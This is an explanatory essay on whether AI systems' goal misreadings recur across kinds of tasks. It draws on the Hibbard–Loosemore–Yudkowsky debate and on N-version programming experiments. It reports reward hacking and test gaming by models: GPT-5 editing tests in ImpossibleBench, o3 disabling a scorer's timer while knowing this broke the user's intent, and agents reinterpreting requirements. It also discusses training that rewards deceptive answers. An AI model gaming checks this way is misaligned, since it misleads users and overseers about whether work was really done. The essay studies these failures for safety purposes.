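# Whether a general AI system's misreadings of a goal recur across its other tasks

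## What does it mean for an AI system to misread a goal, and for the misreading to recur?

A general AI system is one program that does many kinds of work. The best-known examples are assistants that run on large language models, which are programs that learn to continue and answer text from very large amounts of it. The same assistant can repair software, manage a calendar and summarise a report. People direct it mostly in ordinary language, which leaves a good deal unsaid, so the assistant may do something that fits the words of a request but isn't what the person wanted. Researchers have collected such cases for years. It is less clear whether an assistant that misreads a request in one kind of work, such as software repair, will misread a similar request in another, such as managing a calendar, or whether each kind of work goes wrong for its own reasons.

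### Specifications and intended goals

A specification is whatever tells a system what to do, such as a written instruction, a requirements document or a training signal (the score that steers a system's behaviour while it learns). Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, use the term just as broadly and include the choice of training environment. The intended goal is what the people who gave the specification wanted. A specification is ambiguous when it fits two or more goals that call for different behaviour.

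*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from online payments. A checkout keeps timing out, and a user asks a coding agent (an assistant that reads files, edits them and runs programs by itself) to add a module that retries the payment. The logs show that when a payment times out, it has usually gone through and only the reply was lost. The user's goal could therefore be to send the payment again or to make sure that the customer pays exactly once. An agent that assumes the first goal charges people twice.

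Gaps like this are common. In 100 real exchanges between users and coding agents, Liu and colleagues found that 56% of opening instructions left out requirements that later proved necessary. An agent could have used the project itself to infer 52% of the useful requirements that users added later. The team also built test tasks with such gaps, and the success rates of eight leading models were 53 to 67 percentage points lower with the partial instruction than with the full one. The drop was this large partly because the partial instruction never covered more than two of a task's five requirements, so the 56% figure is a better guide to ordinary use.

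A training signal can be ambiguous too, although it contains no words. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent whose designers wanted it to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent learned to flip the red block upside down, which also raises that face and is easier than stacking.

That reward was a poor one, but a system can also misread a goal when the reward is correct. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a game-playing agent that received a reward if and only if it collected a coin. During training, collecting the coin and reaching the end of the level nearly always went together, and the agent learned to go to the end of the level. Nobody could see the difference until reaching the end no longer meant collecting the coin. Researchers call this pattern goal misgeneralization.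 Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, give examples from various domains and stress that the system pursues the unintended goal competently.

A misreading, then, is behaviour that fits some reading of the specification but not the intended goal. Plain inability falls outside the definition. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) draws a similar line between a system that acts incompetently in a new situation and one that competently advances the wrong goal. (Whether a system that misreads goals must also be incompetent elsewhere is a separate dispute.)

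### A running example

An AI assistant might have a habit of making a goal look met without meeting it. When a programmer asks it to make failing tests pass (tests are short programs that check whether other code works), it edits the tests. When a secretary asks it to remove the clashes from a calendar, it deletes the meetings. When a manager asks it to reduce the complaints in a report, it cuts the section that lists them. A second assistant might also edit the tests, but move the clashing meetings to free hours and look into why customers are complaining. Someone who saw only the coding work could not tell the two assistants apart.

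The calendar and report examples are invented, but the one about tests is real. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) quotes a developer whose assistant, faced with failing tests, "just casually deleted my test file". The paper measures this behaviour by altering the tests in two standard collections of programming tasks, SWE-bench (repairs to real software) and LiveCodeBench (self-contained puzzles), so that they contradict the written description. No honest solution can pass the altered tests, so every pass counts as cheating. When a single expected value was altered, GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks and 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks, though it had more tools available for SWE-bench.

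The instructions in that study forbade changes to the tests, so no reading of them allows an agent to edit the tests. An agent that does so fits only the measure, which is whether the tests pass. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure in training or testing without doing what the measure's designers wanted it to track. It still counts as a misreading, because a training signal that rewards passing tests is also a specification.

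A task family is a group of tasks that draw on one competence, such as coding, scheduling or summarising. Recurrence means that the same kind of misreading appears in tasks that draw on a different competence. An assistant that edits tests in two programming languages has shown a habit within one family. If it also deletes meetings when scheduling, the misreading has recurred. Whether a misreading counts as recurring depends on how its kind is described. "Satisfies the visible sign" covers both edited tests and deleted meetings, but "does something the user dislikes" would cover every failure, so any failures in two families would count as recurrence. Anyone testing for recurrence therefore has to settle the description beforehand.

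*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) applies one definition of specification gaming (behaviour that scores highly but that developers or users did not intend) to eight settings, five of which involve no coding. In a customer-service setting, the model can withhold a rating link from angry customers. In a sales setting, it can reach its quota by logging an invalid sale. Every leading model tested did this sort of thing at least sometimes in a majority of the settings, so the behaviour exists in several families, though rates varied between settings. The rates alone don't show whether the failures go together, since a model can fail often in both sales and coding without failing on matching tasks.

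### Comprehension failure, adoption failure and slip

Two assistants can wrongly delete the same meetings for different reasons. In a comprehension failure, the system does not work out the intended goal. In an adoption failure, it can state the intended goal but pursues another. *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018) describes an assistant that goes to buy apples because it thinks its employer likes them, when the employer prefers oranges. Christiano counts this assistant as aligned because it is trying to do what the employer wants and is only wrong about what that is.

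Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, divide harms in much the same way. They call a harm a "mistake" when the system does not know that its developer would object to the outcome, and "misalignment" when it does. In a footnote, they acknowledge that they use "know" very broadly, to cover a learned instinctive bias and even a system whose training led it to believe sincerely that the developer is wrong. Adoption failure depends instead on whether the system can state the goal when asked, which is easier to observe than knowledge in this broad sense.

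That gives a test. Ask the system what the user meant, then watch what it does, and do this several times.

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes how OpenAI's model o3 handled the task of writing a fast routine for a graphics processor. o3's program looked up the answer that the scoring software had already computed, and disabled the step that would have let the scorer measure its real running time. When METR asked o3 whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, o3 answered "no" 10 times out of 10, which makes this an adoption failure. On some other tasks o3 reliably answered that its actions did fit what users wanted, and those look more like comprehension failures. METR contrasts o3 with an older agent that played the boat-racing game Coast Runners and went round in circles collecting points. That agent had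 no general knowledge of what the objects in the game stood for, so it could not have known what its designers intended.

Rewording an instruction does not reliably distinguish comprehension failures from adoption failures. In principle, a clearer instruction should fix only comprehension failures, but the results are mixed. When METR added instructions to solve the task in the intended way or not to cheat, o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. But Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's cheating on one set of tasks from 92% to 1% by changing the prompt, even though the loosest version already forbade changes to the tests. The strict version also included an instruction to stop and report any flawed test, which gave the model an alternative to cheating, so the drop does not prove that the model had misunderstood the looser prompt.

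Repeating a task is meant to catch slips, which are misreadings that do not return reliably when the task runs again. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can lead to different behaviour on different runs. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) put each question to a fixed model at least 30 times and split the error into bias, the part that stays the same, and variance, the part that changes from run to run. If a model picks the same wrong answer every time, its error is all bias. They found that variance made up a larger share of the error the longer the models reasoned or acted, and that a fresh attempt often corrected the failure. A single deleted meeting is therefore weak evidence that a model has a habit of misreading the request.

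The asking half of the test also has a weakness, because the answer depends on how the question is worded. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes agents that consider the correct reading and then find reasons to reject it. One task required a function to repair failed data fields "while preserving structured fields", the ones that had already come through correctly. The agent first planned to do this, but then switched to a design that could overwrite the good fields, noting that this was "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". It had considered the intended goal, then reinterpreted the wording so that it could depart from that goal. The case therefore falls somewhere between a comprehension failure and an adoption failure.

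When a message invited the agent to advise the task's authors on revising their description, the agent reported that its choice violated a strict reading. Wang and Zhang also asked the agent directly, without the advisor's role, whether it had decided to handle any requirement differently. The agent then solved 43.4% of the 113 tasks, no better than with no questions at all, compared with 49.6% with the role. That difference is seven tasks and comes from single runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

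OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to report honestly how well it complied with the letter and the spirit of its instructions. The reports were mostly accurate, and the errors typically came from honest confusion. According to VentureBeat's *The truth serum for AI*, such confusion often arises when instructions are ambiguous. That makes the reports less useful for detecting misreadings, which also happen when instructions are ambiguous. The confusion matters less if the tester already knows the intended goal, because consistently wrong answers to "what did the user want?" are then a sign of a comprehension failure.

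### Independence and correlation in numbers

Suppose someone writes 1,000 ambiguous goals and gives each to an assistant as both a coding task and a calendar task, counting only misreadings that recur when the same task is repeated. The assistant misreads 100 of the coding tasks and 100 of the calendar tasks, or 10% of each. If the misreadings are independent across the two kinds of task, misreading a goal as a coding task makes the assistant no more or less likely to misread it as a calendar task. The chance that it misreads both is then 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or an expected 10 of the 1,000 goals.

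The failure correlation, written φ (the Greek letter phi), measures how far the two yes/no records depart from this. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. When both families have the same misreading rate p, the chance of a double misreading is

P(both) = p² + φ × p(1 − p)

With p = 0.1 and φ = 0.5, the chance that the assistant misreads both tasks in a pair is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%. It misreads 10% of the coding tasks, so when it misreads one, the chance that it also misreads the calendar twin is 0.055 / 0.1 = 55%.

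| Out of 1,000 goals | φ = 0 | φ = 0.5 | φ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread in both forms | 10 | 55 | 100 |
| Misread in one form only | 180 | 90 | 0 |
| Misread in neither | 810 | 855 | 900 |
| Chance of a calendar misreading after a coding misreading | 10% | 55% | 100% |
| Chance of a calendar misreading after a correct coding task | 10% | 5% | 0% |

The total is 200 misreadings in every column. Correlation does not add any; it piles them onto the same goals.

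φ can reach 1 only when both families have the same misreading rate, so a low φ between families with very different rates is poor evidence of independence. For example, GPT-5's rates on the two coding collections are 76% and 2.9%. If tasks with those rates came in matched pairs, φ would be only about 0.10 even if every failure in the 2.9% group fell on a pair that also failed in the 76% group. A high φ does not identify the cause. Some goals may simply be worded worse than others, and a badly worded goal could lead the assistant to misread it in both forms without any general habit of misreading.

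### Why the answer matters

Failures that recur across tasks do more damage than the same number of unrelated failures, because one kind of work often serves as a check on another. Suppose the assistant edits the tests, and faulty software reaches customers, who complain. If the assistant misreads its goal in the same way when it writes the report, it cuts the complaints, and the people who could have found the fault never hear about them. An assistant that only edits tests would leave the complaints in the report for those people to read.

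But a shared failure can also be noticed early, in work where it does little harm. If φ is 0.5, seeing the system edit a test in a practice exercise raises the expected chance that it will delete a meeting on the matching calendar task from 10% to 55%, and seeing it complete the coding task correctly lowers that chance to 5%. METR makes a similar point about blatant cheating, which it calls an "easier-to-spot harbinger of misalignment". It also warns that developers who train away only the cheating they can detect may teach the model to cheat less visibly, so that the habit remains without the early sign.

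If the failures are independent, the damage stays within one kind of task, and whoever fixes the coding problem has no reason to expect the same problem in calendar tasks. But easy checks on one kind of task then don't reveal misreadings in another. The assistant could handle a thousand coding tasks without a fault, and the chance that it misreads the next calendar task would still be 10%.

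## Must a system that misreads its goal also be bad at other tasks?

Some critics of AI risk think that a system which badly misreads its goal must be bad at other things too. Working out what people want takes understanding, they argue, and a system uses the same understanding for everything it does. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. A system works out what a goal means with the same understanding that it uses in its other tasks.
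2. A gross misreading of a goal shows a defect in that understanding.
3. The defect will also appear in the system's other tasks.
4. Therefore a system that grossly misreads its goals will be too incompetent to be dangerous.

The critics' view predicts that a system that misreads its goal will be bad at other tasks, as well as repeating the misreading. If an assistant deletes clashing meetings because it doesn't understand what calendars are for, they would expect it to write poor code and muddled summaries too. But an assistant could make goals look met without meeting them in every kind of work, and otherwise be excellent at all of it. Its misreading would recur without general incompetence, so recurrence alone would not prove the critics right.

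### Smiley faces and dopamine drips

The argument goes back to a dispute over a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. He suggested building machines that would learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher at the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote in a draft book chapter that if such a machine became superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any human, it might count tiny pictures of smiley faces as smiles and fill the galaxy with them.

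Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, objected that the machine in the smiley story would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy yet too unintelligent to tell a smiley from a human face. In an email to Yudkowsky, *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), he asked whether Yudkowsky was predicting a failure of intelligence or of friendliness. The story, he wrote, needs a machine that succeeds at intelligence in general but fails absurdly in the one part that recognises people and their emotions. By then Hibbard had dropped the idea of hard-wired values and wanted machines to keep learning what human happiness looks like.

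Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, extended the charge to a whole class of scenarios. In the title scenario, people program an AI to make humans happy, and it forces everyone onto a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical treated in the story as pure pleasure. Loosemore writes that most of us would question the sanity of a person who seriously proposed something like this, so he finds it odd to call a machine with the same plan superintelligent. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, an online version of the paper, he describes Hibbard's reaction as the majority lay opinion.

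Loosemore traces such scenarios to an assumption he calls the doctrine of logical infallibility. Once a machine built on this doctrine reaches a conclusion, it cannot consider, whatever the evidence, that its reasoning may be wrong. But a very capable machine would know that its abstract concepts have blurry edges, that its probabilities contain errors and that limited resources cut its searches short. Loosemore expects such a machine to notice the contradiction between knowing it is fallible and acting as though it were not, and to redesign itself to remove it.

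The psychologist Steven Pinker made a similar criticism in his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He mocks the idea that an AI could be brilliant enough to rewire brains yet cause havoc through elementary misunderstandings, and he counts the ability to interpret a speaker's intentions in context as part of intelligence. On that view, the first premise is true almost by definition. The definition is reasonable, but it covers only the ability to work out what somebody meant, not what the system then does.

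The word "gross" also matters, because the more absurd a misreading is, the harder it is to believe that a system could make it and still understand people well enough to outwit them. Most misreadings in ordinary work are less absurd. For example, an agent might retry a payment that has already gone through, but a very able engineer who hadn't read the logs could make the same mistake. We can infer little from it about how well either of them does other work.

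### Loosemore's claim about design

Loosemore thinks the frightening scenarios come from one way of building an AI, which he calls canonical logical AI. Such a system stores both its knowledge and its goal as explicit statements made of symbols with clear meanings. A planner breaks the goal into smaller goals, estimates how well each plan would satisfy the goal statement and picks the plan with the highest score. This makes the goal statement a single point of failure. If it is slightly wrong, the error affects every plan, and nothing else the system knows can override it.

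Loosemore prefers a design he calls swarm relaxation, which stores knowledge in many small, interacting elements, most of which have no clear meaning on their own. The links between elements act as weak constraints. Each link favours some combination of elements but can be overridden, and the system settles into whatever state best satisfies the constraints overall. Loosemore expects goals to work in the same way. The system's idea of happiness would then depend on what it knows about consent, fear, health and what people say they want, and a plan to drug everyone by force would conflict with most of that knowledge.

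The calendar assistant shows why this is attractive. Suppose its explicit goal is to bring the number of clashes to zero. It can do that by deleting a meeting or moving it, but moving takes more steps, so it deletes the meeting. Now suppose it instead weighs 20 weak constraints, such as that the organiser expects the meeting to happen, that a guest has booked a train, and that people who complain about clashes usually want to attend both events. Moving the meeting might satisfy 18 of them and deleting it only 4. If one constraint is wrong and ought to count the other way, moving still wins by at least 17 to 5, so an error that would have ruined the logical system's plan hardly matters here.

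In support, Loosemore points out that nobody has built a logical AI with human-level general ability, whereas about seven billion people already exist, and he counts people as swarm relaxation systems. But people are poor evidence that this design produces good goals. Karnofsky (2022), in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, notes that many smart humans pursue aims that look arbitrary, such as fame or lots of sex.

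The design also helps only if the constraints govern the system's actions as well as its knowledge. Today's language models are much closer to Loosemore's preferred design than to the logical one, because their knowledge is spread across a huge number of adjustable values with no clear individual meaning. Yet o3's answers to METR's questions showed that it could identify its timer trick as contrary to the user's intention, and this knowledge didn't prevent it from using the trick. This is possibly because developers still train such models on explicit scores. The single point of failure may then be in the training signal, even though the finished model contains nothing that looks like a goal statement.

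### Knowing the goal and pursuing it

In *Re: Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) replied to Hibbard that "The AI *is* the code". The machine executes its program, and if the program ranks plans by the number of smiles, a more intelligent machine finds plans with more smiles. Its intelligence is part of the program, so it will not review the code from outside and reject it for doing the wrong thing, as people imagine a clever AI would.

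Loosemore replies that developers could add separate code that compares the machine's plans with what the programmers say they intended. He notes that Yudkowsky had suggested the same thing but had added that this code could go wrong too. A machine that tries to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might do it by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why a machine that has to ask first would rewire anyone's brain before asking. He has a point, because a check that always runs first and can veto any plan would block this one. But the protection comes from the authority that developers gave the check, and a machine without such a check does not acquire one by becoming more intelligent.

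In a second email, dated 12 June 2006, Yudkowsky conceded that a superintelligence could tell smileys from smiles. But he argued that sorting them the way somebody wants takes more information than telling them apart. He imagined a machine that learns from three smiles labelled "plus" and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car labelled "minus", and later encounters smileys. A rule that counts only human smiles as plus fits all fifteen training pictures, and so does a rule that also counts smileys. A cleverer machine might well guess which rule its trainers had in mind, but the guess doesn't help if training has already made the machine pursue the other rule.

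The argument over Loosemore's doctrine shows a problem with the second premise. In *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, an online discussion of his paper, a critic says that Yudkowsky doesn't believe in the doctrine. The machine in Yudkowsky's scenario hears people's protests, understands them and updates its beliefs, but it continues the drip because what the programmers wanted plays no part in how it chooses actions. Another participant suggests calling the doctrine "goal infallibility" instead, since the machine can doubt every conclusion it reaches and still have no way to decide that its goal was a mistake.

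A participant in the same discussion points out that Loosemore has described two different machines. One does foolish things because it thinks they are correct, and the other knows they are foolish but has to do them anyway. Loosemore replies that he sees no substantial difference and that he meant something close to the second. But the difference matters a great deal for whether the failure recurs in other tasks. A machine that keeps believing people want the drip, despite everything they say, has a comprehension failure. It handles evidence badly, which should hurt its other work. A machine that knows people don't want the drip but gives it to them anyway has an adoption failure. It believes that people meant something else and that the drip scores highest, and both beliefs can be true.

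Loosemore and his opponents disagree partly about what a goal is. Loosemore treats "make humans happy" as a rough description, and the machine has to find out the details, if necessary by asking people. His opponents picture a goal that comes with a complete definition of happiness. Evidence about what people want can fill in a rough description, but it can't correct a definition that already settles what counts as happiness. Today's assistants get some of each. A typed request is a rough description, which favours Loosemore's view, while a training score is closer to a complete definition.

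Rob Bensinger of MIRI argues against Loosemore's side in the essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. In a passage quoted in Barnett (2023), *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, he argues that programmers write the AI's goal while they only partly understand human values. The AI may later understand those values completely, but it still acts on the goal they originally wrote. The programmers also can't simply tell the early system to become friendly once it knows what friendliness is, because they would have to put "friendly" into code before the system could tell what they meant by the word. Barnett also quotes a comparison with humans from MIRI's research agenda. People who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction do not suddenly decide that contraceptives are abhorrent.

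The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) doubt that what a system knows can stay so separate from what it pursues. Häggström (2021) sets out their argument and answers it in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. Müller and Cannon say that people who warn about AI use "intelligence" in two senses. An AI that could escape human control would need general intelligence, which covers every relevant human ability, including ethical reasoning. But the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving whatever goal one has. They argue that a system with general intelligence would think about its goal, realise that killing everyone to make paperclips is wrong, and choose a better goal.

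Häggström agrees that such a system could think about its goal, but argues that it would judge any alternative by the goal it already has. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to protect ecosystems instead would choose whichever goal led to more paperclips, which would nearly always be its current one. He allows exceptions. If a more powerful AI threatened to destroy every paperclip it found, but offered a permanent heap of 10¹⁷ of them in return for a change of goal, the maximiser would agree because more paperclips would then exist.

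Müller and Cannon also ask why a machine that plays the board game Go could work out that killing all humans would help it win, but not that killing them is bad. According to Häggström, it can consider both thoughts. But if "bad" means "fewer games won", it is false that killing people is bad, other things being equal, and an intelligent system is good at rejecting false claims.

His reply would fail if moral facts exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. Häggström doubts that all three are true, but he admits that his reasoning is a little circular, since it assumes that a machine can have a fixed final goal. The moral question hardly arises with an office assistant, because what the user meant is an ordinary fact that a capable system can often find out. Knowing that fact may not be enough to make the system act on it,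 and it wasn't enough for o3.

### What language models changed

When Yudkowsky and Bensinger wrote their replies, no program could hold a sensible conversation about what someone meant. By 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 could, and Barnett argued that MIRI's researchers should conclude that aligning AI (making it pursue what people intend) is easier than they had thought.

Barnett accepts that MIRI never expected advanced AI to be unable to understand human values, and he doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about them. His argument concerns value identification, a problem he places between understanding and caring. It means producing an explicit function that rates how good or bad any outcome is. MIRI's researchers had described this problem as hard. People can ask GPT-4 whether an outcome is good, and it generally gives a reasonable answer in plain words. Barnett thinks developers will soon be able to use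 such answers as an adequate stand-in for human judgement when they specify a goal. He cites a 2017 talk in which Nate Soares of MIRI compared AI to the enchanted broom in the film *Fantasia*, which floods a room after Mickey Mouse tells it to fill a cauldron. Barnett doesn't expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at tasks like that one.

Some people in the debate treated GPT-4 as a refutation of Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). The essay imagines a device that brings about whatever outcome its user specifies. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building, so the user asks for her to be as far as possible from the building's centre. The device fulfils the request through a gas main explosion that hurls her body into the air. In a note of May 2024, Yudkowsky objected that the essay was about how much information a goal has to contain before it is safe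 to pursue, not about what an AI can understand. The text supports him, because the device isn't an AI and understands nothing. But his reply does not address Barnett's question, which was how hard it is to supply that information. Barnett had already made much the same point about MIRI's view of understanding.

Barnett also quotes Bensinger's admission that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted such command of language so early. This weakens the argument from timing. If a model understands ordinary concepts while it is still too weak to resist correction, developers don't have to define "happy" or "friendly" from scratch. They can let the model learn from text first, and then train it towards concepts it already has. Developers of today's assistants do roughly this when they train a model on people's ratings of its answers, and a limited number of ratings has a large effect because the model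 already knows a good deal about what people like. Critics speak of a "fallacy of dumb superintelligence", the mistake of imagining a machine that surpasses us in everything except common sense about people. They are partly right, because a model's understanding gives developers concepts to train it towards, though it doesn't produce the intended goal by itself.

Barnett's evidence was about a model that generally did what he intended, but later models don't always do what their users intend. GPT-5 cheated in the study by Zhong and colleagues, for example, and a programmer who wants working software may get edited tests instead. Language models have made it far less plausible that an advanced system will fail because it can't tell what people mean, but they are weaker evidence that it will act on that understanding.

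### Why a wrong goal can escape correction

Loosemore has a better argument for the third premise than the charge of contradiction. In discussing his doctrine, he grants that certain planning mechanisms would produce the crazy behaviour in the scenarios. But he thinks a machine of that kind would be harmless, because it would behave incoherently throughout its development and never learn enough about the world to outsmart anyone.

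Whether a system that misreads its goal is also bad at other tasks depends on what corrects its errors as it learns. If an AI designs a bridge with a wrong belief about steel, the bridge sags, whatever the AI wanted it for. Accurate beliefs help with almost any goal, so a system that learns from results will tend to lose its false ones. But a wrong goal may never produce a result that the system counts as an error. For example, a coding assistant's programming mistakes make tests fail, whereas editing a test makes it pass. If the developers reward passing tests, training will both improve the assistant's programming and strengthen its habit of editing tests.

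Yudkowsky saw a version of this asymmetry in the smiley story. While the machine is weak, it cannot make molecular smileys, so nobody can teach it that they don't count. Yudkowsky says that by the time it can make them, its makers' frowns would have to outweigh a vast number of tiny smiling faces. Until then, the intended goal and the wrong one call for the same actions, so the machine's behaviour during development would look coherent.

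Karnofsky describes how ordinary training could favour the wrong goal. A person asks an AI questions and rewards the answers that seem right. The AI might learn to answer honestly, or it might learn to give whatever answer the judge will believe. Suppose, for illustration, that the judge is wrong about 5 questions in 100. Honest answers would earn 95 rewards and believable answers would earn 100. A panel of better judges who are wrong about only 1 question would shrink the gap to 99 against 100, but believable answers would still earn more. To recognise when the believable answer differs from the honest one, an AI has to know a lot about the subject and its judges. Karnofsky assumes extremely capable systems and no specific countermeasures. The argument concerns what training rewards and doesn't prove that any particular model has learned to deceive.

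The asymmetry is weaker for comprehension failures. Christiano's apple-buying assistant is trying to do what its employer wants, so it will learn from a complaint that it made a mistake and buy oranges next time. A system with an adoption failure may understand the complaint just as well but have no reason to change, unless its developers retrain it.

Developers do retrain their systems, of course, and they can remove the misreadings that people notice. People notice some kinds much sooner than others. If an assistant deletes a meeting, somebody soon turns up to an empty room, whereas an edited test can stay in a project for months. So an assistant might start with the same habit in both kinds of work, lose it in calendars and keep it in code. Anyone who then tested the finished assistant would find no recurrence, and might wrongly conclude that the two kinds of misreading had never had a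 common cause. (How far a wrong goal learned in one task spreads to others is a matter for experiment.)

### What competence elsewhere shows about goals

If an assistant misreads a plain request but does well at everything else, its competence is evidence about whether it had a comprehension failure or an adoption failure. Suppose the two seem equally likely at first, and a tester then asks the assistant to explain what people meant by a set of similar requests. Suppose also that an assistant with a comprehension failure would pass this test 20% of the time, and one with an adoption failure 90% of the time. If the assistant passes, the chance of an adoption failure rises from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or about 82%. These numbers are invented, but passing would raise that chance as long as a system that understands people is more likely to pass.

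Hibbard, Loosemore and Pinker treat great competence as a reason to expect no gross misreadings. That is fair for comprehension failures, because a system that can negotiate, teach and write persuasively has to be good at working out what people mean, and it would be strange if that skill failed only when somebody gave it a goal. But competence doesn't protect against adoption failures, and it makes them more harmful because the system is better at getting what it pursues.

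A narrow gap in understanding can do damage without making the whole system incompetent. A defect that recurs in other tasks makes a system too incompetent to be dangerous only if it affects the skills that the harm requires. For example, an agent that misunderstands payment logs can charge people twice without any plan to outwit them, as long as it has access to the payment system and enough programming skill.

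Good work in general is also weak evidence of which goal produced it. According to Karnofsky, a sufficiently capable system with almost any ambitious aim could behave well in training, because good behaviour is the best way to get a good review. The same problem occurs in far simpler systems that don't strategize. Whenever the game-playing agent collected a coin on its way to the end of a level, its behaviour fitted the goal of getting the coin and the goal of reaching the end equally well. Its trainers would have learned more about its goal from one level with the coin moved elsewhere than from another thousand ordinary levels.

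## Why do separately written programs fail on the same inputs?

People have argued about whether a system that misreads a goal must also be incompetent at other tasks, but they have made few measurements. Software engineers have measured something similar since the 1970s by asking several teams to write the same program and counting how often the programs fail on the same input. These experiments test several programs on one task, whereas an assistant is one program doing several tasks, but both cases raise the question of whether failures that look separate have a common cause.

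### Several programs and a vote

In N-version programming, N teams each write a version of a program from the same specification, without consulting each other. All the versions run on every input, and a component called a voter compares their outputs and uses the majority answer. If one version out of three is wrong, the other two outvote it.

Suppose each of three versions fails on a fraction p of inputs, where p is one in 1,000. A two-of-three vote fails when at least two versions fail on the same input. If failures are independent, the probability of this is 3p² − 2p³, or about 3 in a million. If the versions always fail together, the vote fails on one input in 1,000, as often as a single version.

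Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* lists systems that already relied on separately written programs in the 1980s. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control the slats and flaps on its wings, and disconnected the system if they disagreed for too long. Swedish railways near Gothenburg turned signals red when two programs gave different results. Both systems compared two programs rather than taking a vote, but they still depended on the programs not making the same mistake at the same time. Some enthusiasts even suggested that customers could buy versions by mail order from hobbyists, because a vote among the versions would correct for their faults.

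### The Knight–Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson doubted that failures would be independent, because they thought that people who solve a difficult problem tend to make the same mistakes even when they work alone. To test this, they had 27 students write the same program, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. The program reads simulated radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. It does this by checking 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius.

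The specification had proved ambiguous in an earlier experiment on the same problem, so Knight and Leveson rewrote it before giving it to the students. They told the students not to discuss the work and answered questions by email. When a question revealed a general flaw in the specification, they sent the answer to all the students.

Each program had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random inputs. Knight and Leveson used a different set of 200 for each program, because a common set would have filtered out faults that several programs shared. They then ran all 27 programs on one million further inputs and compared their outputs with those of a "gold" program, which had already been through several million tests. They estimated that the million inputs corresponded to about twenty years of use.

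The 27 programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, less than 1% of the total. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates. The difference was about 100 standard deviations. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

The records of individual pairs are even more striking. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs and one from Irvine on 936, and the Irvine program failed on every one of the 323. Independence predicts an overlap of 0.3 inputs. The failure correlation φ for this pair is about 0.59, the highest value that two such different failure rates allow. (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in 2026 with coding agents in place of students, as Shape of Code's *reliability via n version programming* (2026) describes.)

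About half of the 45 faults involved two or more of the programs. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. This works with perfect arithmetic, but rounding causes errors in borderline cases. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made more than one of them fail on the same input only eight times. Programmers also had to check whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, the angle at one of the points is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of these possibilities. As a result, one program failed on 231 inputs and another failed on 37, all of which were among the 231.

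Programs can fail on the same inputs even when their faults are different. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, traced failures back to the code. Some programmers had made equivalent logical errors. Others had made apparently different errors that caused failures on the same inputs, because certain special cases cause difficulty in several parts of the solution. So counting shared mistakes is a poor way to predict how often programs will fail together, and coincident failures don't prove that the programmers made the same mistake.

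### The objections

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment. They complained that the programming process was casual, the programmers came from a classroom, 200 acceptance tests were too few, and the six-page specification was too small to leave much room for diversity. They also had a rival result from a UCLA flight-control experiment with six versions, in which only one identical pair turned up among the 82 faults that the teams removed before acceptance.

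In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answer that their programs were more reliable than the UCLA programs with published failure rates. The students had done their own testing, and the 200 test cases only determined which programs entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson also object to the UCLA team's rival result, because the team counted identical faults rather than coincident failures and did not test for independence. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long because it prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left the six programs less room to differ.

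Knight and Leveson also point to a NASA project whose development method was close to UCLA's. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) reports on the project, in which sixty programmers at four universities wrote twenty versions of an aerospace program. According to Knight and Leveson, these versions did not fail independently either. John Kelly, whom they name among their critics, was one of the project's researchers.

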